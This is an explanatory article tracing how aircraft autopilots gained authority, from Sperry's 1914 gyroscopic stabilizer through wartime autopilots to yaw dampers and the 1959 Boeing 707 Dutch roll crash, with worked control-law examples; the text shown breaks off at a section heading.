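# How autopilots gained authority, from gyroscopic stabilizers to automatic landing, and whether AI can follow the same path

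## What an autopilot does and what its authority is

An autopilot moves an aircraft's controls automatically to keep the aircraft steady or steer it along a chosen path. The first autopilots appeared shortly before the First World War and did little more than hold an aeroplane straight and level. By the mid-1970s, airliners carrying passengers were landing automatically in fog too thick for a crew to land by eye. How did engineers, regulators and airlines come to trust a machine to do this, and could artificial intelligence (AI) earn trust in the same way, through gradual testing?

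Much depends on what exactly the machine controlled at each step, so the controls come first.

### Axes and control surfaces

An aircraft can rotate in three ways. In pitch the nose rises or falls, in roll one wing drops while the other rises, and in yaw the nose swings left or right. *Flight Controls*, a chapter of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) handbook for pilots, pairs each rotation with a hinged surface. The elevator, on the tail, controls pitch. The ailerons, on the outer rear edges of the wings, control roll, and the rudder, on the fin, controls yaw.

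The ailerons move in opposite directions. When the right one goes up and the left one goes down, the right wing loses lift, the left wing gains it, and the aircraft rolls to the right. Since an aircraft turns by banking, whoever or whatever controls the ailerons does most of the steering. But the three axes affect one another. The lowered aileron adds drag as well as lift, and the drag pulls the nose away from the turn, so a coordinated turn needs some rudder. It also needs some elevator, because a banked wing must produce more lift to maintain altitude.

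The pilot also has trim, a small tab or an adjustable tailplane that takes over a steady load on the elevator, so the pilot doesn't have to keep pushing or pulling on the controls.

### Feedback, and loops inside loops

An autopilot works by feedback. It measures what the aircraft is doing, compares that with a target, moves a control so as to shrink the difference, and measures again. Suppose the target is wings level and a gust leaves the right wing 2 degrees low. A gyroscope, a spinning wheel whose axis keeps its direction while the aircraft tilts around it, provides the measurement. The simplest control law multiplies the error by a fixed number, the gain:

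aileron movement = gain × (target bank − measured bank)

With a gain of 0.5, an error of 2 degrees produces 1 degree of aileron to lift the right wing. When the bank has shrunk to 1 degree, the aileron deflection is half a degree, and when the wings are level, the aileron is centered. *The State of the Art of General Aviation Autopilots* (See and Levy, 1980), a survey of light-aircraft equipment for NASA, describes the hardware that does this: a sensor, a computer, and a servo, the motor that moves the control surface in proportion to the error.

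A real aircraft needs more than this law. If the servo lags or the gain is too high, the aircraft is still rolling when it reaches level and swings out the other side, so designers add a term that opposes the rate of roll and damps the swing. A constant imbalance causes a different problem. If one wing tank is fuller than the other, for example, the aircraft may need half a degree of aileron just to stay level. The law above supplies that half degree only when the aircraft is 1 degree off level, so the aircraft settles at that angle unless the designer adds a term that builds up for as long as the error lasts.

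So far the autopilot only holds an attitude. To make it go somewhere, engineers wrap a slower loop around the fast one. The fast loop, which holds attitude or damps oscillation, is the inner loop. The outer loop looks at something that changes more slowly, such as heading, height or position on a radio beam, and gives the inner loop its target. Heading hold is a good example. In a steady, coordinated turn,

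rate of turn = *g* × tan(bank) ÷ speed

where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. At 70 metres per second, roughly an airliner's speed on approach, 10 degrees of bank turns the aircraft by about 1.4 degrees every second. An outer loop can therefore correct a heading error by asking for a bank angle in proportion to it: 10 degrees off course, 10 degrees of bank, then less and less as the nose comes round. The inner loop moves the ailerons to achieve whatever bank the outer loop asks for. See and Levy found that most heading-hold systems in their survey worked this way, and that an autopilot following a radio beam added yet another loop outside, which turned the beam error into a heading.

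This nesting helped engineers develop autopilots step by step, because they could get the inner loop right and then add outer loops without redesigning the loops inside them. It also gave them a convenient place to set a limit. If the designer caps the target bank at 25 degrees, a wildly wrong heading signal produces at most a steady turn. The cap doesn't protect against a fault in the inner loop or the servo. Such a fault may drive a control to the end of its travel, which engineers call a hardover.

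### Four measures of authority

An automatic system's authority is what it can do to the aircraft. It has four measures: which controls the system moves, how far it can move them, in which phases of flight it may do so, and whether the pilot can recover when it fails. An autopilot can gain authority by one measure without gaining it by the others.

The easiest part of an autopilot's authority to see is which controls it moves. A wing leveller has a single servo, on the ailerons. Most light aircraft with an autopilot have a two-axis system. According to the FAA's *Automated Flight Control*, this controls pitch and roll, and can hold a heading and height or follow a navigation signal. A three-axis system adds the rudder. Counting servos can be misleading, though, because a minor control can have a lot of authority. See and Levy describe what can happen when a trim motor runs away. The autopilot's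 elevator servo holds against the growing load, so the aircraft keeps flying smoothly and the pilot may not notice anything wrong. If the pilot then disconnects the autopilot, or the servo's clutch slips, nothing holds against the load and the aircraft manoeuvres violently.

The force a system can apply often limits how far it can move a control. *Flight Control*, by the avionics maker Garmin, describes a present-day design in which the electronics limit the servo's speed and torque, and a slip clutch lets the pilot move the controls by hand against the engaged autopilot. Engineers used to call this overpowering the autopilot; later rules use the term override. See and Levy list typical electric servos of their day at 50 to 150 inch-pounds of torque (about 6 to 17 newton metres). The air load on a deflected surface grows roughly with the square of airspeed, so at twice the speed a torque-limited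 servo can move the surface only about a quarter as far. This is useful because it more or less offsets the greater effect of each degree of deflection at the higher speed.

A weak autopilot can also be dangerous, because it can reach the limit of its authority. The FAA's *Approval of Flight Guidance Systems* (2014), its guidance on autopilots for airliners, lists a serious fuel imbalance and a dead engine among the conditions that can push the autopilot's commands close to their maximum. If the autopilot disengages at that point, the pilot receives an aircraft already badly out of balance. The FAA wants the system to alert the crew before this happens.

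The rules account for phase of flight mainly through a minimum use height, the lowest height at which the autopilot may stay engaged. Under the FAA's criteria, it should be high enough that a probable fault is unlikely to carry the aircraft unacceptably close to the ground or an obstacle. Lowering this height gives the autopilot more authority, even if the equipment doesn't change.

FAA rules for airliners require a quick-disengagement control on each pilot's control wheel, but this helps the pilot recover from an autopilot fault only if there is time to recognise the fault and press the button. See and Levy report a certification test for light aircraft in which the pilot recognises a failure, waits three seconds, and must then recover while keeping the aircraft between 0 and 2 *g*. Failures are also more dangerous near the ground. The effects that the FAA has classed as hazardous in past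 certifications include a bank of more than 60 degrees en route, or of more than 30 degrees below 1,000 feet.

For a long time regulators could rely on the pilot to deal with a failed autopilot, as long as the autopilot was weak enough and the aircraft high enough for the pilot to recover. They can't rely on this during a landing in fog, because the aircraft is too close to the ground.

### The instrument landing system and its categories

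Most automatic landings follow the instrument landing system (ILS), a pair of radio beams that the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, adopted as a world standard after the Second World War. The localizer, sent from an antenna beyond the far end of the runway, marks the centreline. The glideslope, sent from an antenna beside the runway, marks the descent path, usually at about 3 degrees. Each beam carries two tones, at 90 and 150 hertz, whose relative strength varies across the beam. The tones are equally strong on the correct line, and the receiver turns any difference between them into a needle movement for the pilot or an error signal for an autopilot's outer loop.

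The signal measures an angle, and this causes trouble close in. For small angles,

error in degrees ≈ 57.3 × sideways distance ÷ distance from the transmitter

An aircraft 30 metres off the centreline shows an error of about 0.3 degrees at 6 kilometres from the localizer antenna and about 1.1 degrees at 1.5 kilometres. An autopilot with a fixed gain would therefore respond four times as strongly to the same displacement at the shorter distance, and the aircraft could begin to weave where steadiness matters most. See and Levy describe the usual remedy of reducing the gain as the aircraft gets closer. They also note that automatic landing was still beyond the light-aircraft autopilots of 1980. Hills and large buildings also reflect the beams and bend them, and an autopilot that tracks a beam closely will follow the bends.

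Whether a crew may land depends on two quantities. Decision height is the height at which the crew must abandon the landing unless they have the required visual reference. Runway visual range (RVR) is how far a pilot on the centreline can see the runway's markings or lights, and airports usually measure it with instruments beside the runway. ICAO sorted low-visibility landings into categories by these two figures. At 70 metres per second on a 3-degree slope, an aircraft descends about 12 feet a second. Dividing the decision height by this rate gives a rough estimate of the time left, ignoring the flare, the nose-up manoeuvre that slows the descent just before touchdown.

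| Category | Decision height | Lowest RVR | Time left at the lowest decision height |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 200 feet | 550 metres | 17 seconds |
| II | between 200 and 100 feet | 300 metres | 8 seconds |
| IIIa | commonly as low as 50 feet | 200 metres | 4 seconds |
| IIIb | below 50 feet, or none | about 75 metres in Europe, 90 in the US | under 4 seconds |
| IIIc | none | none | none |

Airlines have never used Category IIIc, since an aircraft that lands in zero visibility cannot then find its way to the terminal.

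If a pilot needs three seconds to react, the aircraft descends about 36 feet in that time, which is tolerable at 200 feet but is most of the remaining height at 50. A weak autopilot and an alert pilot are therefore no longer enough protection in Category III. Depending on the conditions, the system must either fail without disturbing the flight path (fail-passive) or finish the landing after a single failure (fail-operational).

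The figures have changed over time, so comparing an old approval with a new one depends on knowing which definitions applied. An older FAA circular allowed Category IIIa landings with no decision height, whereas the table gives 50 feet. In 2011 the agency dropped its definitions of IIIa, IIIb and IIIc, according to AINonline's *Draft AC Reflects Changes to IFR Approaches* (2018), and international practice has moved the same way. The FAA's *Criteria for Approval/Authorization of All Weather Operations* (2018) instead divides Category III by runway visual range and by whether the equipment is fail-passive or fail-operational. That document covers the airline's permission to operate. The FAA approves the aircraft's equipment separately, and issued new criteria for doing so in May 2026, in *Airworthiness Approval of Airborne Systems used for Takeoff, Precision Approach, Landing* (2026). The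 older labels remain useful for the history because engineers and airlines worked under them.

### The main steps, 1914 to 1975

Automatic landing was achieved long before it was authorized. Vintage Aviation News' *The First Automatic Airplane Landing* dates the first complete automatic landing, by a US Army crew, to August 1937. Passengers on a scheduled flight first experienced part of an automatic landing almost 28 years later, according to *Ear‐to‐ground* (1965), a notice in an aeronautical engineering journal. Much of the time in between went into test flying. Britain's Blind Landing Experimental Unit, which the government set up at the end of the Second World War, had made more than 2,000 automatic landings by October 1958, a former member recalls in *The development of Automatic Landing*. The dates for the first Category II and III milestones come from *Foggy Landings* (2013), by the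 aviation journalist Thomas.

| Date | Step | What the automatic system did |
|---|---|---|
| 1914 | Lawrence Sperry demonstrates a gyroscopic stabilizer in Paris | Held the aircraft level in flight |
| 23 August 1937 | A US Army aircraft makes the first complete automatic landing | Flew the approach and touchdown, as an experiment |
| 1947 | A US Air Force transport crosses the Atlantic under automatic control | Flew the whole trip, take-off and landing included, as a demonstration |
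| October 1958 | The Blind Landing Experimental Unit passes 2,000 automatic landings | Landed test aircraft repeatedly |
| 10 June 1965 | A British European Airways Trident makes the first Autoflare landing on a scheduled flight, a week after regulators approve the system | Controlled pitch in the flare while the pilot steered |
| 7 February 1968 | The Trident reaches Category II | Flew approaches to lower decision heights |
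| 28 December 1968 | The French Caravelle becomes the first airliner to gain Category III certification | Landed the aircraft in low visibility |
| 9 January 1969 | An Air Inter Caravelle lands at Paris in real Category IIIa conditions on a commercial flight | Did the same with passengers aboard |
| 1972 | The Trident gains Category IIIa approval | Landed with a very low decision height |
| 1975 | The Trident gains Category IIIb approval | Landed in still lower visibility |

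## 1912 to 1945: Gyroscopic stabilizers and the first autopilots

Inventors were working on automatic control for fixed-wing aircraft as early as 1873, about 30 years before the Wright brothers flew (Howard, 1973, *Automatic flight controls in fixed wing aircraft*). Among other things, they lacked a good way to tell whether an aircraft was level.

### Finding level with a gyroscope

A pendulum measures bank well enough on the ground, but not in a coordinated turn. The aircraft is accelerating towards the inside of the turn, and the combined effect of gravity and that acceleration pulls the pendulum straight towards the aircraft's floor. The pendulum therefore hangs in the middle of its scale whether the wings are level or banked at 30 degrees. A pilot's sense of balance is wrong in much the same way, so pilots had to learn to disregard their senses and rely on gyroscopic instruments to fly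 in cloud (*Flying Blind*, Invention & Technology).

A gyroscope mounted in pivoted rings avoids this error. If its axis starts out vertical, the angle between the axis and the aircraft gives the bank or the pitch, in a turn as well as in straight flight.

The difficulty is drift. Any torque on the wheel makes its axis swing slowly sideways, a motion called precession:

precession rate = torque ÷ angular momentum of the wheel

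A gyroscope drifts if its mounting is even slightly unbalanced. With a one-kilogram disc, 10 centimetres across, spinning at 7,000 revolutions a minute, one gram of imbalance 5 centimetres out on the mounting makes the axis drift by nearly 2 degrees a minute. After ten minutes, an autopilot using that gyroscope could be holding the aircraft almost 20 degrees away from level. Even a perfect gyroscope eventually becomes inaccurate, because its axis stays fixed relative to the stars while the Earth turns.

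Designers therefore let gravity correct the gyroscope slowly. In Lawrence Sperry's patent *Steering and balancing* (1916), the gyroscope is pendulous, meaning it carries extra weight below its pivot, so its axis circles slowly round the vertical instead of wandering away from it. In a long turn, though, the extra weight responds to the same false vertical as a pendulum does. A stronger correction reduces drift on a straight course but increases the error in turns.

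### Sperry's stabilizer

Lawrence's father, the American inventor Elmer Sperry, first used gyroscopes in ships. *Elmer Ambrose Sperry* (Hunsaker, 1954) describes his ship stabilizers, in which a large spinning wheel pushed directly against the roll of the hull. Some experimenters tried the same method in aeroplanes, with a wheel heavy and fast enough to resist gusts by itself. Lawrence Sperry used small gyroscopes only as sensors, and another source of power moved the controls.

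William Scheck's article for HistoryNet gives the fullest account of Sperry's device. A small windmill generator on the upper wing powered four gyroscopes. When the aircraft tilted, a linkage from the gyroscopes opened valves, and compressed air drove pistons that moved the control surfaces. The apparatus weighed 40 pounds (18 kilograms) and fitted in a space 18 inches square and 12 inches high. It also had an airspeed sensor, which put the aircraft into a glide if it flew too slowly and risked a stall. The design in Sperry's patent let the pilot choose between manual and automatic control. Its hand levers moved with the control surfaces so that a student could learn from them.

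The US Navy paid for the research and assigned a pilot, Lieutenant Patrick Bellinger, to the tests. Bellinger didn't trust the stabilizer and tended to grab the controls whenever it seemed slow. On one flight he deliberately held back, but for too long, and the flying boat crashed into the water near San Diego. Neither man was seriously hurt, and according to HistoryNet the crash turned Bellinger into a supporter. Sperry then had to make more routine adjustments, such as offsetting the rudder to counter engine torque and setting the ailerons to suit each aircraft's centre of gravity.

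### The demonstration of 18 June 1914

In June 1914, the Aero Club of France held an aircraft safety competition on the Seine near Paris. Sperry's Curtiss flying boat was the only one of the 57 aircraft entered that had a gyroscopic stabilizer. Sperry flew past the crowd with both hands in the air. According to *Aircrew and Automation* (1985), his mechanic, Emil Cachin, climbed out along the wing to about 7 feet from the fuselage, and spectators could see the ailerons move to balance his weight. On the last pass, according to HistoryNet, both men were out on the wings, leaving the pilot's seat empty. Sperry won the 50,000-franc prize.

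This was a better experiment than it looks, because Cachin's weight, unlike a gust, was a steady load. A 70-kilogram man standing 7 feet out on the wing produces a rolling moment of about 1,400 newton metres, and the stabilizer had to hold the ailerons over for as long as he stood there. If it moved them strictly in proportion to the error, the aircraft must have flown with that wing slightly low, like the aircraft with the unbalanced fuel tanks in the previous section. A tilt of a degree or two would have been hard to see from the riverbank.

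Each pass was too short to show much about drift, and the flight didn't test reliability over months of use. The weather was sunny, so the pilot could see the horizon and could have corrected the aircraft himself on any pass when he was in his seat. HistoryNet also reports that the stabilizer performed an unassisted take-off and landing for a French officer. This is hard to believe, because the device measured attitude and airspeed but not height, so it could not time the flare.

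### Why adoption took so long

According to HistoryNet, Sperry returned from Britain in 1916 with a briefcase full of orders. But in *Aeroplane Stability and the Automatic Pilot*, Meredith and Cooke (1937) counted only about ten years of proven use in Britain and rather less in the United States. They wrote that automatic pilots were "gradually coming into general use". These accounts leave a gap of about a decade between Sperry's orders and proven use in Britain.

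Some of the resistance came from experienced aviators. Orville Wright had no faith in the principle of the Sperry gyroscope, according to the bibliography entry for Aircraft's *Orville Wright Talks on Automatic Stability* (1912), and three years later he was testing his own gravity-based stabilizer. Pilots also disliked any device that took over all the hand controls, according to a popular book from about 1911 reproduced in Bookdome's *How An Aeroplane Is Balanced Part 5*. They would have preferred one that disengaged as soon as they moved the controls themselves, a reasonable request that autopilot designers spent decades trying to meet in various forms.

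Stabilizers were also awkward to install. Pilots of Curtiss aircraft worked the ailerons by leaning against a shoulder yoke, while other makers used armrests, wheels or several sticks, so a stabilizer made for one type didn't fit another. Installation became easier once manufacturers settled on a central stick and rudder pedals. Weight and upkeep probably counted against stabilizers too. Hunsaker reports that Elmer Sperry's ship stabilizers worked well, but that shipowners gave them up because of the weight, expense and maintenance. On a small biplane, 40 pounds of gyroscopes and air valves must also have been hard to justify.

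A cheaper alternative was to build some stability into the aircraft by angling the wings upwards and enlarging the tail. Haus (1936) set out the limits of this approach mathematically in *Automatic Stabilization*, a survey translated for the US government's aeronautics committee. A stable aeroplane may return to level after a gust, but it won't return to its old heading, because no aerodynamic force depends on heading. And when designers enlarged the fin to make an aeroplane fly straighter, they often caused or worsened spiral instability, in which a small bank slowly steepens by itself. If the bank doubles every 20 seconds, 1 degree becomes 8 degrees after a minute and 64 after two. A pilot who glances at the horizon now and then corrects this without noticing, but making the same correction for ten hours, or in cloud, is exhausting, so the autopilot became more useful as flights got longer.

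### Pilotless targets and "George"

In Britain, the autopilot grew out of work on pilotless aircraft. The Royal Aircraft Establishment (RAE), the government's research centre at Farnborough, had worked on an "Aerial Target" in 1916 but shelved it because it lacked a proper autopilot. The Royal Navy later backed a new attempt because it wanted a target for anti-aircraft gunners. In *The Modern Auto-Pilot*, Meredith (1949) recalls that the RAE succeeded in 1925 after a series of failures, most of which he attributes to a single unsuspected effect.

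The rudder took its signal from a gyroscope whose axis lay roughly horizontal, pointing along the flight path. If the axis tilts down a little, a roll looks to the sensor like a change of heading:

tan(false heading error) = tan(tilt) × sin(bank)

With 5 degrees of tilt, a bank of 20 degrees produces a false heading error of 1.7 degrees. The autopilot moves the rudder to correct it, which yaws the aircraft. The yaw makes one wing travel faster and produce more lift, so the aircraft rolls again. Roll and yaw reinforce each other, even though the rudder control would have been stable if the aircraft could yaw but not roll. The engineers discovered this when they lost control of unmanned aircraft.

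The RAE's Automatic Pilot Mark 1 followed in 1930. According to Smith's *The Royal Aircraft Establishment* (1981), pilots called it "George", and it was standard equipment on British military and civil aircraft for many years. In the United States, Sperry's company had also worked on a pilotless flying bomb during the First World War, with limited success.

### Wiley Post and the first airline autopilots

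The American pilot Wiley Post gave the autopilot its most famous early test in July 1933, when he flew round the world alone in his Lockheed Vega, *Winnie Mae*, with a Sperry autopilot and a radio direction finder. He had made the trip with a navigator in 1931. Physics Today's *First solo flight around the world* (2016) gives his solo time as 7 days, 18 hours and 49 minutes.

That was 21 hours faster than his earlier record, even though the autopilot delayed him. He reached Berlin non-stop in 26 hours, but trouble with the autopilot then forced him down in Moscow, and *Winnie Mae* needed more repairs at Novosibirsk and Irkutsk, according to the National Park Service's *Wiley Post*. He had planned on six days and five stops, but bad weather and a faulty oil line on the autopilot prevented this, and he made 11 stops, according to Air & Space Magazine's *Wiley Post's Historic Around-the-World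 Flight*. On the last leg he fell asleep over the Canadian Rockies, and the aircraft went on flying straight and level. The autopilot made a solo flight of this length bearable, and perhaps possible at all, but it was one of the least reliable things on the aircraft. Post could tolerate that because he could fly by hand to the next airfield when it broke.

Time's *Aeronautics Gyroscopic Stabilizer* describes a demonstration flight in a Ford passenger transport on which the pilot scarcely touched the controls except at take-off and landing. Haus found that by the mid-1930s, automatic stabilizers were usual equipment on certain American transport types. But Meredith, looking back in 1949, thought the autopilot had still been in its infancy in 1937.

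### Displacement and rate

Most of these autopilots used the control law from the previous section. Engineers call it the displacement law, because the control moves in proportion to how far the aircraft is from its target.

A gyroscope and a valve can't achieve this alone. The valve stays open as long as there is an error, and the servo keeps moving while the valve is open, so the control would reach the end of its travel before the aircraft had responded. Haus describes a mechanism, which engineers call follow-up, that stops the servo once the control has moved far enough for the error.

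A slow servo can make an aircraft's swings past level grow. Suppose that each degree of control movement accelerates the aircraft's rotation by 2 degrees per second every second, that the gain is 0.5, and that the air provides no damping. The aircraft then swings about level with a period of about 6 seconds. If the servo lags by a fifth of a second, each swing is nearly twice as big as the one before. Real aircraft have some damping, which keeps the swings from growing until the gain or the lag gets too large.

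The cure is the damping term from the previous section, which engineers call the rate law:

control movement = −*K*ᵣ × rate of rotation

Adding a rate term to the displacement law in the example, with a gain *K*ᵣ of 0.7, makes the aircraft return to its target and overshoot by only a few per cent. Elmer Sperry knew the principle from ships. Lecture slides from LTH, the engineering faculty at Lund University, quote his remark that an experienced helmsman will "meet" the helm, putting it over the other way before the ship swings past the heading. To measure the rate directly, designers used a gyroscope held by a restraint, which it pressed against whenever the aircraft rotated.

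An autopilot that worked from rate of rotation alone would be steady, but it wouldn't hold an attitude. An aircraft in a constant 20-degree bank isn't rolling, so the autopilot would leave the ailerons centred and the aircraft would stay banked. An autopilot can calculate the angle by adding up the rate over time, but the errors add up too. If the instrument shows 0.02 degrees per second when the aircraft isn't rotating, the calculated angle is out by 1.2 degrees after a minute and by 12 after ten. A rate gyroscope is therefore most useful over a few seconds, and holding an attitude for hours takes a displacement gyroscope with a slow correction from gravity or a compass. The German Siemens and Askania autopilots in Haus's survey used both kinds of signal, moving the rudder according to heading and rate of turn.

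Haus notes that gyroscopic autopilots reacted very suddenly in rough air. They held the aircraft's attitude but not its height, so a rising current carried the aircraft up with its nose level.

### Bombers and bombsights

The RAF's *Sperry Gyro Pilot* (1942), a set of typed training notes for the Catalina, a twin-engined flying boat, illustrates what using a wartime autopilot involved. One gyroscope sensed heading and another sensed pitch and bank. Air valves relayed their signals to oil-driven pistons in the control cables. An adjustable valve on each axis set how fast the piston could move, and so how quickly the autopilot responded. Closing the valve fully locked that control in place.

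Before take-off, while still on the water, the pilot felt each control for springiness, a sign of air bubbles in the oil. If he found any, he held the controls at full travel for at least half a minute to force the air out. The autopilot had to be off for take-off. In the air, he checked vacuum and oil pressure, trimmed the aircraft until it would fly hands-off, and matched the autopilot's pointers to the gyroscopes. He trimmed and matched first because any difference between where the aircraft was and where the autopilot was set to hold it would cause a sudden control movement. He then engaged the autopilot slowly, keeping his hands on the controls to feel whether it was working.

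Bombing required more accuracy than patrol flying. Ignoring air resistance, a bomb dropped from 6,000 metres by an aircraft flying at 100 metres per second falls for about 35 seconds and travels 3.5 kilometres forward. If the aircraft's track is off by 1 degree at release, the bomb lands about 60 metres to one side. Small errors in bank also matter, because a wing held 1 degree low turns the aircraft by about a tenth of a degree every second, or 3 degrees over a half-minute run to the target.

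The Sperry A-3, the commercial autopilot on early B-17 bombers, had this problem. Its servos were slow and it tended to overcorrect, particularly in rough air. Sperry's all-electric A-5 used faster gyroscopes, and its vacuum-tube amplifiers calculated how quickly an error was changing as well as how big it was, which in effect added a rate term to the displacement law.

The company also designed the A-5 to work with a bombsight. American bombers carried the Norden or the Sperry sight, each a telescope with its own gyroscopes and a mechanical computer. As the bombardier kept the sight on the target, his adjustments went to the autopilot, which turned the aircraft. The sight calculated when to release the bombs. The bombsight and bombardier formed an outer loop, as described in the previous section, with the bombardier doing the measuring. This let the autopilot steer towards something outside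 the aircraft, which attitude and heading hold alone could not do. During the bombing run the pilot no longer chose the heading, but he could still switch the autopilot off.

By 1945 experimenters had also begun using autopilots in landing trials, but crews relied on them for hours of level cruise. A later RAF manual, *Autopilots and Autostabilizers*, gives the autopilot's main purpose as relieving the pilot's fatigue on long flights, especially in bad weather. The pilot took off and landed by hand, reset the heading gyroscope against the compass as it drifted, and watched the gauges. If something failed at 10,000 feet, he turned the autopilot off and flew the aircraft himself.

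## 1947 to 1960: Yaw dampers that pilots could not do without

A bomber crew in 1945 could switch off a faulty autopilot and lose little except rest. Some of the large swept-wing jets that followed swung from side to side for a long time after every gust, and pilots found the swing hard to stop by hand. Engineers added a yaw damper, which moves the rudder automatically to damp the oscillation. Crews came to depend on it more than on any earlier autopilot, even though it moved only the rudder, and by only a few degrees.

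### Dutch roll

Suppose a gust swings the nose to the left. The aircraft keeps travelling in its old direction for a moment, so the air meets it slightly from the right. If the wings are swept back, the right wing lies more squarely across this airflow than the left. In simple theory, with 35 degrees of sweep and the nose 5 degrees off the direction of travel, the right wing produces about 13 per cent more lift than the left, and the aircraft rolls left. Meanwhile the fin swings the nose back to the right, like a weathervane. The nose overshoots, the air meets the aircraft from the left, and the same thing happens in the other direction.

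Pilots call this Dutch roll, after the rolling gait of Dutch speed skaters, as the former 707 pilot Grimstead explains in *Skating on Thin Air*. Most aircraft do it to some extent. What matters is how quickly the swing dies away, which engineers express as a damping ratio, *z*. At zero the swing never shrinks, and at 1 the aircraft returns to its course without overshooting. In between,

cycles to half amplitude = 0.11 × √(1 − *z*²) ÷ *z*

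where 0.11 is the natural logarithm of 2 divided by 2π. With *z* = 0.03 the swing takes about 3.7 cycles to halve, and with *z* = 0.2 it takes 0.54. If each cycle lasts 5 seconds, that is the difference between 18 seconds and less than 3. In rough air, a poorly damped aircraft meets the next gust long before it has settled from the last one.

Damping is weaker at high altitude. An aircraft must fly faster in thinner air to support the same weight at the same angle to the airflow. The fin's weathervane force then stays about the same, because it depends on air density times the square of speed, but the forces that resist rotation fall, because they depend on density times speed. At 50,000 feet, where the air has about 15 per cent of its sea-level density, these forces are about 40 per cent as strong as at sea level.

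Campbell and McKinney (1954), in *A Study of the Problem of Designing Airplanes with Satisfactory Inherent Damping*, calculated the effect for a family of imaginary jet fighters. Aspect ratio in the table measures how long and narrow a wing is. All the figures are for the same lift coefficient, which measures how much lift a wing produces for its area, the airspeed and the air density.

| Wing | Time to half amplitude at sea level | Time to half amplitude at 50,000 feet |
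|---|---|---|
| Unswept, aspect ratio 6 | 3.6 seconds | 11 seconds |
| Unswept, aspect ratio 3 | 4.1 seconds | 13 seconds |
| Swept 30 degrees, aspect ratio 4.5 | 4.7 seconds | 20 seconds |
| Swept 45 degrees, aspect ratio 3 | 8.6 seconds | 71 seconds |
| Swept 60 degrees, aspect ratio 1.5 | the swing grows | the swing grows |

Comparing the two wings with an aspect ratio of 3 shows the effect of sweep alone. At 50,000 feet, 45 degrees of sweep increases the time from 13 seconds to 71, or about 19 complete swings. Campbell and McKinney meant these figures to show trends, and warned against using them to predict the behaviour of a particular aircraft.

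### The B-47 and its yaw damper

Boeing's B-47 bomber, which first flew in December 1947, was the first large swept-wing aircraft. According to Plane & Pilot's *This Incredible Plane*, the prototype had serious Dutch roll, which a yaw damper solved.

Boeing engineers Cook, Pfafman and Schairer (1954) explain in *Airplane Yaw Damper*, a patent filed in 1950, why pilots of large aircraft struggled to stop the swing themselves. At high altitude there is little outside to judge the swing against, so the pilot notices it late. The heavy aircraft then responds slowly, so the pilot holds the rudder over for too long and the tail swings out the other side. The rudder damps the swing best when it opposes the rate of yaw at that moment. In a 5-second oscillation, a pilot who makes this correction 1.25 seconds late, a quarter of a cycle, adds no damping, and one who is any later makes the swing bigger.

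The damper uses the rate law from the previous section. A rate gyroscope, preferably near the aircraft's centre of gravity, produces a voltage proportional to the rate of yaw. The voltage drives a small electric motor, which turns a crank that lengthens or shortens one link in the rudder linkage by less than half an inch. This moves the rudder without moving the pilot's pedals. When the tail swings left, it moves fastest at the centre of its swing, so the rudder is furthest left at that point and pushes the tail back to the right. The rudder is centred again by the time the tail stops and reverses.

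Cook and colleagues give a gain of 0.3 to 1.3 degrees of rudder for each degree per second of yaw, and say that the aircraft flew best at the highest setting. A simplified calculation that treats yaw alone gives an idea of what this gain can do:

added damping ratio = gain × rudder effectiveness × period ÷ 4π

If each degree of rudder changes the yaw rate by a third of a degree per second every second, a damper with a gain of 1.3 adds about 0.17 to the damping ratio of a swing with a 5-second period. An aircraft with a damping ratio of 0.03 would then have one of 0.2, so the swing would halve in about half a cycle instead of nearly four.

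A turn is also a yaw, and this simple damper would resist it. The 10-degree bank in the first section, which turned an airliner by 1.4 degrees per second, would produce almost 2 degrees of rudder against the turn. AOPA's *Yaw dampers* points out that an aircraft whose damper really stopped all yaw would not turn very well. Engineers therefore add a filter, known as a washout, that removes the steady part of the signal:

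rudder = gain × (yaw rate − recent average yaw rate), in the direction that opposes the yaw

If the average mostly covers the last few seconds, a 5-second oscillation passes through the filter almost unchanged, because its swings to left and right nearly cancel in the average. In a steady turn, the average rises to match the yaw rate and the rudder returns to centre. With a time constant of 4 seconds, the damper's resistance falls to 5 per cent of its initial value after 12 seconds. The patent covers dampers with and without the filter. Without it, the pilot had to push the pedals further in a turn, which the engineers considered a small drawback compared with the benefit of stability in straight flight.

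They also preferred to limit the damper to 5 degrees of rudder each way, and they designed it so that the pilot could overpower it at any time. The 5-degree limit was an early case of the limits on servo travel that later became a standard protection, but it makes the damper less effective in large swings. At the highest gain, a 5-second swing of about 3 degrees to each side uses the whole 5 degrees. If the swing is four times as large, the damper provides only about a third of its usual damping, so it works mainly by stopping small swings before they grow.

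### The Boeing 707 and the crash of October 1959

Grimstead recalls that Dutch roll was a problem on all early jetliners and got worse at higher altitudes, higher weights and lower airspeeds. Instructors demonstrated it to airline pilots training on the 707, Boeing's first jet airliner.

On 19 October 1959, Boeing test pilot Russell Baum was instructing John Berke, a captain with the American airline Braniff, in a new 707 that Boeing had not yet delivered. Powell's *Oso was site of Boeing's only commercial-jet crash in state* reports that this was Berke's first training flight in the type. According to the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives, Baum started a Dutch roll that reached 40 to 60 degrees of bank, more than the company allowed for the demonstration. Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Boeing 707-227 N7071, Monday 19 October 1959* says the crew lost control and then regained it,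 but three of the four engines broke away during the recovery and a fire started. The aircraft crash-landed beside a river, and four of the eight people aboard died.

The Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives' *Crash of a Boeing 707-227 near Arlington* reproduces the official finding that the aircraft's structure failed during an improper attempt to recover from a Dutch roll that exceeded the company's bank limits. Airline passengers would never have experienced a manoeuvre like this, so the crash is weak evidence that the 707 was dangerous in ordinary service. But it is evidence against relying on pilot skill alone, because the captain in training, who had more than 23,000 flying hours, and the instructor, who was a test pilot, couldn't stop a large Dutch roll without breaking the aircraft.

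It was the second fatal 707 training accident in about two months. In August, an American Airlines 707 had crashed on Long Island during an approach with two engines throttled back, killing all five crew. Britain's Air Registration Board, which had to approve the 707 before the airline BOAC could fly it, was uneasy about how the aircraft rolled and yawed at low speed. The board's chief test pilot, D. P. Davies, flew the aircraft, and in early February 1960 the board was still withholding approval. The US authorities approved the same series on 12 February, according to the FAA's *Type Certificate Data Sheet No. 4A26* (1984).

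FlightGlobal's obituary of Davies credits him with persuading Boeing to fit a bigger fin and full-time power assistance for the rudder. The new fin was 35 inches (about 90 centimetres) taller, and Boeing added a second, small fin under the tail. The company had already been working on similar changes for other 707s, so the idea wasn't purely British. The changes were meant to deal with engine failure as well as Dutch roll. When an engine fails, the engines on the other side pull the nose round, and a bigger fin and a stronger rudder help the pilot hold the aircraft straight.

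### Fix the airframe or rely on the damper

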